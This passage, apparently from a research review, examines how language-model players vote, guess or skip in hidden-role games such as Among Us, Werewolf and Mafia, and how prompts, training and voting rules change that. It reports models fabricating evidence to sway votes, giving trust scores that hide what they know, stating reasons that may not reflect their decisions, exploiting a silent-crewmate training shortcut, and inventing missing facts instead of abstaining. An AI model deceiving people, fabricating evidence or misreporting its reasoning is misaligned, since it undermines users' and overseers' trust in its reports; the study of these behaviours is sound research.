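Guessed votes are the easiest to recognise, because the model's output describes them as guesses. One example from SocialGrid reads "No evidence to distinguish, voting randomly." Such votes lost an average of 0.36 points, whereas a skip would have earned 0.05.

Ejecting the wrong player also brings the impostors closer to winning. Skipping is harder to justify once only five players are left, including both impostors, because even a blind vote then earns points on average. Shindo and colleagues don't break down the votes cast without evidence by group size, so it is unclear how many should have been skips.

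The counting rule also affects the outcome. In SocialGrid, the player with the most votes leaves and a tie removes nobody, but it's unclear from the description whether skips count against accusations. If they don't, the two impostors could eject anyone they liked when all five crewmates skip.

The 15.7% is a share of the votes that named someone. Crewmates who had no evidence and skipped are missing from the data, so the figure can't show how often a lack of evidence led to a guess.

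Yuan and colleagues used a stricter test in QUACK, checking each accusation made in discussion against the game's log. They found that 11.5% of accusations were unsupported, meaning that the accuser had seen nothing relevant and nobody had named that suspect earlier in the meeting. In one such accusation, a player run by GPT-5.5 said it "didn't see anyone" and couldn't "clear or accuse directly", then named Bob as the most suspicious because of his route and timing.

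That accusation may not have been a pure guess, because a player can work out from other people's accounts that only Bob could have reached the body. An accusation reached this way would still count as unsupported under the test.

### Weak cues

In SocialGrid, the most common reasons were about how a player moved, as in "player2 moved erratically, reducing trust." The voting prompt lists erratic movement and being near a body as suspicious, so crewmates who cite either may be following the prompt rather than coming up with the cue themselves.

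Standing still is a poor sign of guilt, because a player doing a long task stays in one place for 13 actions. Shindo and colleagues checked the thoughts accompanying votes for individual words. Votes were correct 8.5% of the time when the thought mentioned "stationary" and 13.3% of the time when it didn't. Mentioning "erratic" made almost no difference, at 12.4% against 12.9%. These accuracies are far below 40% and, judging by the word counts, seem to come from a sample of about 20,300 votes, so they are useful only for comparing words.

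Votes based on weak cues were right 43.9% of the time, which is above the average for all votes, but that doesn't prove that the cues help. These votes may have come later in the game, when fewer players are left and a random guess is more likely to be right. A better test would compare how often impostors and crewmates move erratically. If both do so equally often, erratic movement doesn't help identify the impostor.

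Slips of the tongue are also weak cues. In *God I Love AIslop* (2026), the blogger sylvia describes a filmed game of Mafia between ten models. On the first day, DeepSeek V3.2 suggested looking at who had been quiet "yesterday". Grok 4.1 pointed out that there had been no previous day, and the other eight players all voted out DeepSeek, which was innocent.

### Trusting a deceiver who cooperates

A typical thought in this category is "player5 completed tasks consistently", with a trust score of 0.9 for player5, who is an impostor. The impostors' prompt encourages them to pretend to do tasks when others are nearby, so appearing to do tasks is weak evidence of innocence.

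These votes were less accurate than the rest, which the totals imply were right roughly 46% to 52% of the time, depending on which overall accuracy is correct. Part of this gap arises because ruling out an impostor lowers the chance of guessing correctly. In a full group, a crewmate who rules out one impostor and guesses among the other five players has a 20% chance of finding the second, compared with 33% for one who guesses without ruling anyone out.

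To spot this error in a transcript, researchers need to check which players the voter cleared as well as which one it accused. A vote for a crewmate may look like the result of a weak cue when the voter had already ruled out both impostors because they were working hard.

### Following other players

The order of accusations can show whether a voter followed someone else. In one of the games that Karpov and colleagues recorded, six players were alive, and two had Gray as their top suspect. Logan, who was Mafia, criticised Gray's account of the first night, and the number rose to four. It rose to five after Finley, who was also Mafia, joined in. All five then voted for Gray.

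Bailey, one of the players who switched, changed its top suspect from Logan to Gray after Finley spoke. But it still classified Gray as a villager, and its confidence in that fell only from 80 to 75. This suggests the discussion changed whom Bailey was willing to vote for more than what it believed about Gray's role.

Accusations can also change beliefs. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 open models 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another. The models answered as a villager and reported how each message changed their view of both players, on a scale from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards werewolf).

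A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by an average of 0.98 when it came from a villager and 0.74 when it came from a werewolf. In both cases, the models became less suspicious of the accuser. When they already trusted the accuser, accusations from villagers and werewolves had almost the same effect (0.94 and 0.96).

An observer who trusts two accusers equally has no reason to treat them differently, so the error behind this last result is trusting the werewolf in the first place. The models' response to werewolves they already distrusted is harder to defend, because those werewolves' accusations still raised suspicion of the target by 0.14 on average. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better, with suspicion of the target falling by 0.12 and suspicion of the accuser rising by 0.47. Yang and colleagues measured beliefs, not votes, and each model saw its own earlier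 rating, which may have influenced its second answer.

Even honest players can mislead those who follow them. In QUACK, 43.4% of accusations relied on another player having already named the suspect. Innocent players were wrong in 15.1% of their checkable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen. One player reported seeing Diana alive after she had been killed. In the blog's Mafia game, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly suspected GPT-5.1 because of an earlier vote. Claude Sonnet, also innocent, replied that many others had voted the same way. In fact, only the three mafiosi had voted that way, but Flash backed down.

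Fu studied influence on a larger scale in the Impostor Game, the four-player word game described earlier, by treating players as points in a network and votes as the links between them. Models in more central positions had more influence over the outcome, with a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.61 between detecting the impostor and doing well. A model can therefore sway a vote without being good at finding the impostor, although part of the stronger correlation may arise because centrality and influence both draw on the same votes.

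Speaking order had a small effect. Speaking in the middle or at the end reduced the impostor's chance of winning by about 1.1 percentage points.

Copying another player's accusation is not always a mistake. In SocialGym's Insider, Qwen3-1.7B's players usually accused the right person when they copied. Switching votes late can also be tactical. In two other voting games, Survivor and Dead Last, He and colleagues found that models voted 83% of the time for the player they had publicly urged others to remove, compared with 25% by chance. When strong models voted for someone else, they were usually joining another player's call after their own had lost support.

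### Ignoring what a suspect wants

A group can correctly identify who is acting suspiciously and still be wrong to eject that player. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester to a ten-player game with two werewolves. If the others vote the Jester out, it wins and everyone else loses, so it tries to look guilty.

With GPT-4.1 in every role, the werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 7 of 10 games, and in 6 of another 10 in which the Jester had notes from earlier games. The werewolves knew who their teammates were, so they knew any other suspicious player was either innocent or the Jester. Their prompt also included a warning not to vote someone out just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester. They made this mistake in 20% to 30% of games with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30% to 40% with Llama-3.3-70B. These figures are rough because each condition had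 only ten games, but when Mittal shuffled the roles and ran about 30 more games per condition with GPT-4.1, the rate reached 93% in games where the Jester had notes.

Another test suggests that the Jester caused the problem. When Mittal replaced it with an ordinary villager, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of games with a Jester. Voting for the most suspicious player worked well when only werewolves had a reason to behave suspiciously.

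The models may also have made this error because they failed to recognise the Jester. A separate model that read the transcripts identified the Jester correctly 25% of the time, no better than chance among four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing to distinguish a Jester from a werewolf. The test doesn't establish this, because another reader might have found clues that this model missed.

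Even a player who can't tell a werewolf from the Jester should be more careful when there is a Jester. Suppose the villagers would win 50% of the time if they ejected nobody, 70% if they ejected a werewolf and never if they ejected the Jester. If the suspect must be one or the other, ejecting a werewolf gains 20 points (*G*) and ejecting the Jester loses 50 (*L*), so players should be more than 71% sure that the suspect is a werewolf before voting to eject. In a transcript, a voter making this error lists reasons why a player looks guilty without mentioning why that player might want to look guilty.

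### Skipping when the evidence was enough

A skip is too cautious if the player's suspicion was strong enough to justify a vote. Studies rarely record how strong the suspicion was, but QUACK's skip rates give an upper limit on how often its players skipped too cautiously. The table shows each model's average results when it played the innocent side, over three sets of 30 games.

| Model | Skip rate | Accuracy of cast votes |
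|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 71.1% |

Claude skipped about 1% of its chances to vote and named an innocent player in about 32%. For Gemini, the figures were 11% and about 26%. Even if every skip was a mistake, wrong accusations were far more common, although the prompt told players to skip if they had no strong suspect. Skip rates also depended on the opponent. GPT-5.5 never skipped against Claude but skipped 11.9% of the time against Gemini.

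The blog's Mafia game may be an example of overcaution, but it is a single anecdote, and sylvia mostly paraphrases the models' reasons. On the second day, three of the eight surviving players were mafiosi. Llama 4 voted for GPT-4o because nobody had implicated or cleared it. The other two mafiosi, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voted for GPT-4o.

Three innocent players abstained. Grok, the sheriff, had investigated Kimi K2 and found it innocent, so Grok refused to vote against Kimi even though Kimi had voted against Grok. Claude Sonnet criticised Llama's vote as baseless but didn't vote against Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash also abstained. The game counted these abstentions as skips, so "nobody" and GPT-4o tied on three votes each and everyone stayed.

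In sylvia's view, the three votes for GPT-4o should have lost the mafiosi the game immediately. That judgment benefits from hindsight, since innocent players can also follow one another's votes. Flash's skip was useful because if Flash had voted for Llama instead, GPT-4o would have had the most votes and been ejected. Ejecting Llama would have taken at least four votes.

The delay did no harm in this game. Nobody died that night, Grok investigated Llama and found that it was Mafia, and the group voted Llama out the next day. So skipping can be the best vote given how the others have voted, even when the player's stated reasons make it look timid.

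### How far a stated reason shows the real cause

A model's explanation is evidence about its vote, but it may leave out what decided the vote. Karpov and colleagues warn that their players' private answers depend on the wording of the questions and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations.

SocialGrid's impostors show that even numerical answers can be misleading. Impostors know who their partner is. Yet in 84.3% of their votes, they named a crewmate and gave their partner a trust score of at least 0.7, which should mean the partner is probably a crewmate. The scores were part of the impostors' act, or at least didn't reflect what they knew. Crewmates have less reason to pretend, but they may still give a reason because it fits the vote.

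Asking the same question again shows whether an answer is stable. Karpov and colleagues asked players for their top suspect five times at each of nine saved points. The answers often disagreed during introductions and at night, but all five matched at each of the two voting points. The sample is small, and a model can give the same inaccurate explanation every time.

A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and run the vote again. Suppose a model votes for Blue and explains that Blue moved erratically. Researchers can return to the moment before the vote and run it 20 times with the erratic movements in the prompt and 20 times without them. If the model votes for Blue 18 times with the movements but only 4 times without them, they were probably the main cause. If it still votes for Blue 18 times without them, they probably weren't. Removing another player's earlier accusation against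 Blue would similarly test whether the model was following that player.

Karpov and colleagues' replays come close to this. At each of 11 saved votes, they replaced a player's statement with each of 19 alternatives and continued the game once from all 20 versions, including the original. Eight of the 11 were wrong votes that they had selected, and the villagers won only 9 of the 160 continuations from those eight. However, a new statement could change both the player's wording and its vote, and each version ran only once, so the replays can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the wording or luck. They also don't test which cue led to the original vote.

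## Changing how readily models vote

The rules of discussion, the prompt and training can all change how often a model accuses someone. Any of them may lead the model to vote on weaker evidence, make it better at identifying the deceiver, or both. Voting on weaker evidence adds wrong votes as well as right ones, so a rise in correct ejections doesn't by itself show that detection has improved.

### The three stages of an AmongUs-X meeting

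In the simulator that AmongUs-X builds on, players get almost the same instructions in every round of a meeting, and later speakers often copy earlier accusations. Mirakhor gave each round its own rules:

- **Testimony:** Players report only facts, in two to four sentences, and may not accuse anyone.
- **Cross-examination:** Players look for contradictions and must answer earlier questions instead of asking them again.
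- **Final statement:** Players must be decisive about their vote. They may not make new accusations, but they must point out questions that nobody has answered.

The software assigns roles to speakers, including a "Detective", who knows where others were but saw no crime, and a "Bystander", who has no strong evidence and mainly reports its own movements. If several players have the same role, the software gives them different speaking styles to discourage copying.

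The first two stages could improve detection by bringing out evidence, while the third could lower the threshold by pushing players to decide.

### What happened without the stages

Mirakhor compared meetings with and without the three stages. The first two rows below come from a chart and the last from the text.

| | With the stages | Without the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | 37.3% | 47.3% |
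| Ejection success rate | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Ejection accuracy | 76.2% | 54.5% |

Mirakhor doesn't reconcile the chart with the text, or explain why ejection success fell by 7 percentage points and ejection accuracy by 22.

If the skip rate is the share of meetings that ended in a skip, and the success rate is the share of all meetings that ejected an impostor, then the stages made groups readier to eject someone but hardly any more accurate. On that reading, 62.7% of meetings with the stages didn't end in a skip, and 40.2% of all meetings ejected an impostor, so groups ejected an impostor in 64.1% of the meetings that didn't end in a skip. Without the stages, the first two figures were 52.7% and 33.3%, which gives 63.2%.

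Ejection accuracy suggests the opposite. If this is the share of ejections that removed an impostor, groups ejected someone in 53% of meetings with the stages (40.2 / 76.2) and 61% without them (33.3 / 54.5). The stages would then have made groups eject less often and choose much better. But 61% and a skip rate of 47.3% add up to more than 100%, so the three figures can't all be interpreted this way for the same meetings. They could be consistent if the skip rate counts individual votes.

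Skipping was more common without the stages under either reading of the figures, which supports Mirakhor's view that crewmates fail to commit to an ejection without them. Whether the stages also improved detection depends on which reading is correct.

Mirakhor gives these percentages without the number of meetings. If meetings were independent, distinguishing a 10-point change in the skip rate from chance would take about 190 meetings of each kind. An ejection accuracy of 54.5% could be 600 correct ejections out of 1,100 or 6 out of 11. With only 11 ejections, the 95% interval would be 28% to 79%.

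A more informative experiment would keep the testimony and cross-examination and remove only the instruction to be decisive. If players then skipped more but were just as accurate at any given skip rate, the instruction had lowered their threshold for voting.

### What players gain from hearing one another

Discussion affected detection more clearly in SocialGym's Werewolf, where villagers' accuracy fell to about chance without it. Removing it also removed the reasoning that models write out before they vote, so He and colleagues tried a third version in which each player reasoned privately instead of speaking.

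| | With discussion | Private reasoning only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves' win rate, all models | 56% | 69% | 73% |
| Win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers | 96% | 22% | 30% |

Private reasoning made little difference, so most of the benefit came from evidence villagers got from other players, including the Seer. Their threshold for voting may also have changed, but the results don't include abstention rates for the three versions.

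Talking can also help a group agree on a target without changing anyone's threshold or suspicions. In SocialGym's version of Survivor, where nobody has a secret role, 78% of ballots named the player the group voted out when there was discussion, compared with 62% when there was none. Random voting would give 55%. In a hidden-role game, better agreement would produce more ejections even if each player skipped as often.

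AmongUs-X also checks messages before other players see them. For example, if a speaker describes a room it never visited, the software rejects the message and has the model write another. With this check, the share of crewmates' messages containing invented observations fell from 26.3% to 7.8%, and the share that copied other players fell from 24.9% to 8.4%. More truthful messages should make deceivers easier to detect, but Mirakhor did not measure the check's effect on votes.

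### Advice to cast "probe" votes

He and colleagues tested whether written strategy notes help GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B in the hidden-role games Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. They put the notes at the start of the prompt for every player on one side, while the other side used the same model without notes. They tested each side in 60 games of each type.

For one set of notes, GPT-5-mini read the rules of a game, wrote a strategy, and then criticised and revised it twice without playing. Its notes for Werewolf recommended "probe" votes, such as "I'll vote X now to see who defends them." The results were poor:

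| GPT-5-mini in Werewolf | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers' votes that named a werewolf | 68% | 48% |
| Villagers' win rate | 63% | 40% |
| Werewolves' win rate | 37% | 18% |

The 95% Wilson intervals for the villagers' win rates are 51% to 74% without the notes and 29% to 53% with them.

A probe vote counts like any other vote, and in this game the villagers may not get another chance to vote using what they learn. The game starts with four villagers and two werewolves, so the werewolves win after one kill and one wrong ejection.

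The notes seem to have done their damage by changing whom the villagers accused, and probably not by lowering their threshold for voting. In SocialGym's main tournament, the villagers played by GPT-5-mini voted at every opportunity on the first day, so the notes could have turned few skips into accusations. The villagers may have suspected the right players but voted for others as a test, which would make their votes less accurate without making them worse at detection. Asking them just before the vote whom they suspected would have shown whether this happened.

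The notes hurt the werewolves for a different reason, apparently by leading them to make calls for probe votes that revealed who they were. Both werewolves made these calls on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers, who didn't have the notes, cast 82% of their votes for werewolves.

### Other strategy notes

He and colleagues also tried several other kinds of text. They measured the change in each side's Elo rating, which depends on its odds of winning. A drop of 97 points would lower a 66% win rate to about 53%. The table shows the average change for the majority side across the three games, with 95% intervals.

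| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General game advice | −41 (−111 to +30) | +51 (−28 to +143) |
| Advice about everyday social life | +7 (−66 to +86) | −91 (−163 to −28) |
| Notes written from the rules and revised twice | −55 (−131 to +15) | −33 (−106 to +37) |
| Lessons from the side's last three losses | +10 (−64 to +87) | −16 (−94 to +57) |
| Notes from practice at the same game | +26 (−46 to +104) | +53 (−15 to +127) |
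| Notes from practice at other games | −64 (−145 to +10) | −117 (−209 to −39) |
| One set of notes from practice at all the games | −97 (−173 to −26) | −82 (−176 to −8) |

None of these texts reliably helped the majority side. Four of the 14 intervals exclude zero, all for texts that made the majority side do worse. Notes from practice at the same game raised GPT-5-mini's average over both sides by 51 points (interval 16 to 90), but mainly by helping the werewolves, whose win rate rose from 37% to 67%.

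The effect could also vary greatly between versions of the notes. GPT-5-mini revised its practice notes three times, playing ten more games before each revision. With the four versions, its villagers won 72%, 63%, 40% and 77% of their Werewolf games, so a test of only the third version would have made practice notes look harmful.

These are win rates, so they don't show whether the notes changed how readily the villagers voted or how well they detected the deceiver. A much shorter text can change how often a model declines to answer, as Moon's one-line instruction did in question-answering tests.

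### Training a model to identify the impostor

Sarkar and colleagues trained small language models to play crewmates in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. One kind of training, which they call "listening", used the voting probabilities that the software collected during discussions. It raised the probability that the model gave to the real impostor. If that probability is *p*, the penalty is

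−log *p*

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51.

After this training, accuracy rose from 20% to 62% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 22% to 65% for one with 7 billion. Even the smallest model, with 169 million parameters, reached 60%, far above the largest model's accuracy before training. These results are strong evidence that the models became better at detection, at least in this game.

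The same training probably also lowers the threshold for voting. If the model gives the real impostor a probability of 0.5, its penalty is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to innocent players or to abstaining. Abstaining is never the right answer to who the impostor is, so a model minimises its average penalty by giving that option no probability, however weak the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues let players abstain in the real vote but don't report how often players did.

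To teach a model when to skip, the training has to treat a skip differently from a wrong accusation, as SocialGrid's rewards do.

### Training a model to win

Sarkar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for winning and for finishing tasks. Crewmates won more often than before training but were bad at identifying the impostor. Even a model that had already had the listening training soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

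A reward for winning is a weak signal of whether a single vote was correct. A crewmate may vote correctly and still lose, or vote for an innocent player and win because the others chose the impostor.

Combining this reward with the listening training worked much better. Sarkar and colleagues also added a reward for useful messages, equal to the change in the total probability that the other players assigned to the real impostor. If three crewmates' probabilities rise from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 after a message, the speaker earns 0.5. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on wins and tasks alone, although the reward for messages contributed relatively little. The researchers scored these crewmates by wins, so the 62% accuracy applies only to the model with just the listening training.

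Some of what the models learned was of little use outside the training games. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so the impostor was the only player who spoke and everyone voted it out. This produced nearly perfect win rates at first, but any impostor that knew this could have defeated the strategy by also staying silent. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training.

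The trained crewmates also made up evidence to persuade others to vote for the right player. This can make a group's votes more accurate but its discussion less reliable. A crewmate that accepts invented evidence against the impostor may also accept it against an innocent player.

### Reasoning training and declining to answer

Many recent models have had extra training to reason step by step before they answer, and there is evidence that this makes them less willing to decline a question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for example because a key detail is missing or the question assumes something false. They counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it didn't know, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

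To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the original models, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information.

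With more room to reason, s1.1 answered ordinary questions more accurately, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. In the Tülu 3 models, abstention fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer, which suggests that the threshold is at least part of the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

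But doubts in the reasoning are not a reliable signal either. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted them as abstentions, a larger share of abstentions were on questions the model should have answered. The effect was especially strong for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and criticise its own work. A system prompt listing situations in which to abstain worked better. It raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without adding many unnecessary abstentions.

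### What carries over to votes

If training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for declining to answer, a model has a reason to guess. The same is probably true of a voter trained only to name the deceiver.

The 24% figure doesn't apply directly to hidden-role games, though. Abstaining is always right when a question has no answer, but these games always have a deceiver to find, and the best choice depends on the evidence, the payoffs and the number of players left. Kirichenko and colleagues may also count an answer with a caveat as an abstention, whereas a vote in a game counts even if the player voices doubts about it.

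A crewmate who missed the murder lacks information that would settle the matter, so the closest comparison is with questions that leave out a necessary detail. The Tülu models abstained on these questions less often after their general training, with a sharp drop at the first stage, when they learned from example answers. Reasoning training may therefore not be the only reason models are reluctant to abstain.

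AmongUs-X includes a small test of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano in a voting game, with and without a reasoning mode. With reasoning, their detection skill rose by 0.033, 0.011 and 0.013, respectively. But their crewmates won 139 of 180 games in total, compared with 138 without it. The impostors could also reason, which may have cancelled out the crewmates' advantage. Mirakhor doesn't give skip rates for these models, so we can't tell whether reasoning made them more or less willing to accuse.

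### A procedure for tuning a voter

To find out whether a change is an improvement, and why, researchers can follow these steps:

1. **Fix the payoffs.** Decide what a right vote, a wrong vote and a skip are worth before looking at any results. If the value of a skip depends on the number of living players, set the payoffs separately for each group size.
2. **Measure the curve.** Save a large set of games at the moment before each vote. Ask for the model's suspicions in a separate copy of the conversation, let it vote, and plot its accuracy against its skip rate.
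3. **Change one thing.** Add one instruction, for example, or replace the model with a trained version, but don't do both. To change only the threshold, leave the model alone and have the software turn every accusation below a chosen probability into a skip.
4. **Measure both rates again.** Use the same saved votes and the same payoffs, and run each vote several times if the model's output is partly random.

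Suppose a model has 200 chances to vote. It skips 80 times, votes correctly 72 times and names an innocent player 48 times. A right vote earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 2 and a skip earns nothing, so the model scores 120.

Given a new instruction to be decisive, the model skips only 40 times, and 88 of its 160 votes are right. Its hit rate rises from 36% to 44%, but its accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. It casts 40 more votes than before and gets 16 more right. That is 40%, the accuracy at which voting and skipping are worth the same under these payoffs, so its score stays at 120.

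To test whether the instruction also changed how well the model detects deceivers, the researchers take the 40 of its 80 original skips in which it was most suspicious of someone and count how many of those suspects were deceivers. If 16 were, the original model would also have been right in 88 of 160 votes at this skip rate, so the instruction only lowered its threshold for voting. If only 8 were, it would have been right in 80, so the instruction also improved its choice of suspects. If 24 were, the instruction made that choice worse.

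Researchers then need to repeat the comparison in new games that they didn't use for tuning. Saved votes can't show how other players would respond to a more aggressive voter. A deceiver might join in that voter's accusations, and innocent players might start to suspect the voter.

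## Combining cautious and aggressive voters into one decision

A group's decision depends on both how readily each player votes and how the rules count ballots. The same caution can help a group under one rule and stop it from ejecting anyone under another.

### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a poorly informed voter can do better by abstaining, even when voting takes no effort or money. In the paper's example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. At least one voter knows which is better, while the others know only that the status quo is better with probability 0.9. The option with more votes wins, and abstentions don't count.

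Even an uninformed voter who is 90% sure of the answer can do harm but no good by voting for the status quo if all the other uninformed voters abstain. The informed voters all choose the better option, so one extra vote can change the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and the extra vote opposes that voter.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory experimentally in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*. Their results supported the theory's predictions and were clear evidence against the idea that voters simply back whichever option looks better to them.

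### One witness and two guessers

Suppose White saw Blue commit a murder. Orange and Cyan know only that the deceiver is Blue or Black, and they don't know whether to believe White. If all three vote, and Orange and Cyan guess at random, Blue gets a majority unless they both name Black, which happens a quarter of the time. If Orange and Cyan abstain, White decides alone and is always right. If they skip and skips count as votes, "nobody" beats Blue by 2 to 1.

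| What the two guessers do | Blue leaves | Black leaves | Nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| One votes, one abstains or skips | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both abstain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both skip | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Blue and Black would also vote in a real meeting. If they vote for each other, their ballots cancel out and every figure in the table stays the same.

When skips count, the guessers should never both skip. If *G* is the gain from a right ejection and *L* is the loss from a wrong one, two guesses are worth 0.75*G* − 0.25*L* on average, while one guess and one skip are worth 0.5*G*. Both should guess if *G* is larger than *L*, and one should skip if *L* is larger. They would have to arrange this during the discussion, because everyone votes at once.

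Abstaining also stops being the best choice if the guessers have some evidence and the witness may be mistaken. Suppose White is right with probability *w* and each of the others with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The other two should leave the decision to White only if

*w* / (1 − *w*) > (*q* / (1 − *q*))²

If they are right 60% of the time, White has to be right more than 69% of the time, and if they are right 70% of the time, more than 84%. A player with fairly good evidence should therefore often vote even when someone else is better informed.

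### Knowing when to leave the decision to others

Abstaining helps only if the right players do it. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a lower bound on a group's chance of being right when its members first learn how reliable they are. Each member answers practice questions and learns which answers were right. It then votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above 50%. A member that starts with no opinion about its accuracy and gets three of five practice questions right is about 65% confident of this. It therefore votes if the required confidence is 50% and abstains if the required confidence is 75%.

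Karge checked the bound with simulations, not with language models. The proof also assumes that members make errors independently and that abstentions don't count. In a hidden-role game, practice can teach a player that it is usually a good detective, but the player also needs to recognise when it has missed a particular murder.

Current models are generally better at acting than at recognising when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests single agents on tasks they should carry out and on variants they should decline. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining, at 79.0% against 76.5% for acting. These tasks don't involve voting, but a model that acts when it should hold back could also cast a vote that outweighs a witness's.

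### Does agreement help crewmates win?

If skips count as ballots, crewmates need to agree on a target as well as suspect the right player. The crewmate ratings in Mirakhor's AmongUs-X fit this idea. They correlated at +0.83 with agreement among the crewmates and at +0.81 with detection skill. With only 20 models, the difference between these correlations is too small to be meaningful. The 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.61 to 0.93, and the interval for the second is similar.

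Mirakhor concludes that crewmates win by recognising the impostor and voting as a bloc. That is plausible under a plurality rule, but agreement could correlate with winning without contributing to it. Crewmates who all work out that Blue is guilty will intend to vote for Blue, so better detection produces more agreement. Clear evidence, such as a murder with several witnesses, also improves both detection and agreement.

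Separating the effects of detection and agreement requires knowing how the two correlate across the models. Mirakhor reports how each correlates with the rating, but not how they correlate with each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, agreement would still correlate with the rating at 0.84 after controlling for detection. If it were 0.9, that figure would fall to about 0.40.

The crewmates in each game are also copies of one model, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. And the measure can rise when the group is no closer to a decision, because it compares the spread of the crewmates' voting intentions with the widest spread possible over only the options that received any support. For example, an even split between two suspects scores 0, but moving 1% of the support from one of them to a third suspect raises the score to 0.32.

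A direct test of whether agreement helps the crewmates would start from saved meetings and keep each crewmate's suspicions fixed. In one version, the crewmates would vote as usual. In the other, the software would cast all their ballots for the player they suspected most on average. If the crewmates won more often in the second version, agreement would have helped them without any change in their individual suspicions.

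### Plurality, majority and unanimity

Suppose seven players are alive, two of them deceivers. Three crewmates vote for Blue, who is a deceiver, two crewmates skip, and both deceivers vote for Black. Under a plurality rule, Blue leaves with three votes. If ejection requires a majority of the living players, Blue is one vote short and stays. If it requires a majority of the votes that name someone, Blue leaves with three out of five. Under unanimity, nobody leaves.

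Deceivers make strict voting rules much harder to satisfy than they appear. With seven players alive, a majority of the living is four, so four of the five crewmates have to agree if neither deceiver votes with them. With six players alive, the majority is still four, so all four remaining crewmates have to agree. If a rule requires every player's consent, the deceivers can block any ejection.

How strict a rule should be depends on how readily the voters accuse. Imagine five voters judging one suspect. Aggressive voters accuse a guilty suspect 90% of the time and an innocent one 50% of the time. Cautious voters accuse a guilty suspect 50% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, these are the chances that they eject the suspect:

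| Accusations needed | Aggressive voters, guilty suspect | Aggressive voters, innocent suspect | Cautious voters, guilty suspect | Cautious voters, innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 97% | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | over 99% | 81% | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 92% | 19% | 19% | under 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 3% | under 1% |

If guilty and innocent suspects are equally common and *G* equals *L*, the best rule is the one with the largest gap between the chance of ejecting a guilty suspect and the chance of ejecting an innocent one. That rule requires four accusations for aggressive voters and two for cautious voters, with a gap of 73 percentage points in both cases. Requiring a simple majority of three reduces the gap to 49 points, because aggressive voters then eject too many innocent players and cautious voters miss too many deceivers.

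In a mixed group, the strength of the evidence from a ballot depends on who cast it. A cautious voter is five times as likely to accuse a guilty suspect as an innocent one (50% against 10%), while an aggressive voter is only 1.8 times as likely. A refusal to accuse is stronger evidence from an aggressive voter, who refuses five times as often when the suspect is innocent. If a cautious voter accuses and an aggressive one doesn't, the two ballots cancel out exactly. Counting one vote for ejection and one against therefore gives the right result in this case, but if both voters accuse, the cautious voter's accusation should count for more.

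### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote can allow for such differences. With two suspects and independent voters, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, which has the same effect as abstaining. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41 and one who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, so a single 95% voter would outweigh seven 60% voters.

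*DarkForest* (2026) combined several agents' answers to exam-style and legal questions. Giving more reliable agents larger weights raised accuracy modestly, from 53.00% to 56.38% on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, and from 65.00% to 66.60% on LegalBench.

Choosing the weights is harder in hidden-role games. If the weights depend on players' stated confidence, a deceiver can claim to be certain. Weights based on accuracy in past games avoid this, but they can't show which player is a deceiver in the current game, so a model with an excellent record as a crewmate would still have the most influence when it was the impostor.

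### Experiments on voting and consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in otherwise identical set-ups. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, discussed a question. Under the consensus rules, the discussion ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed on an answer. Under the voting rules, the copies chose among several proposed answers after three rounds of discussion.

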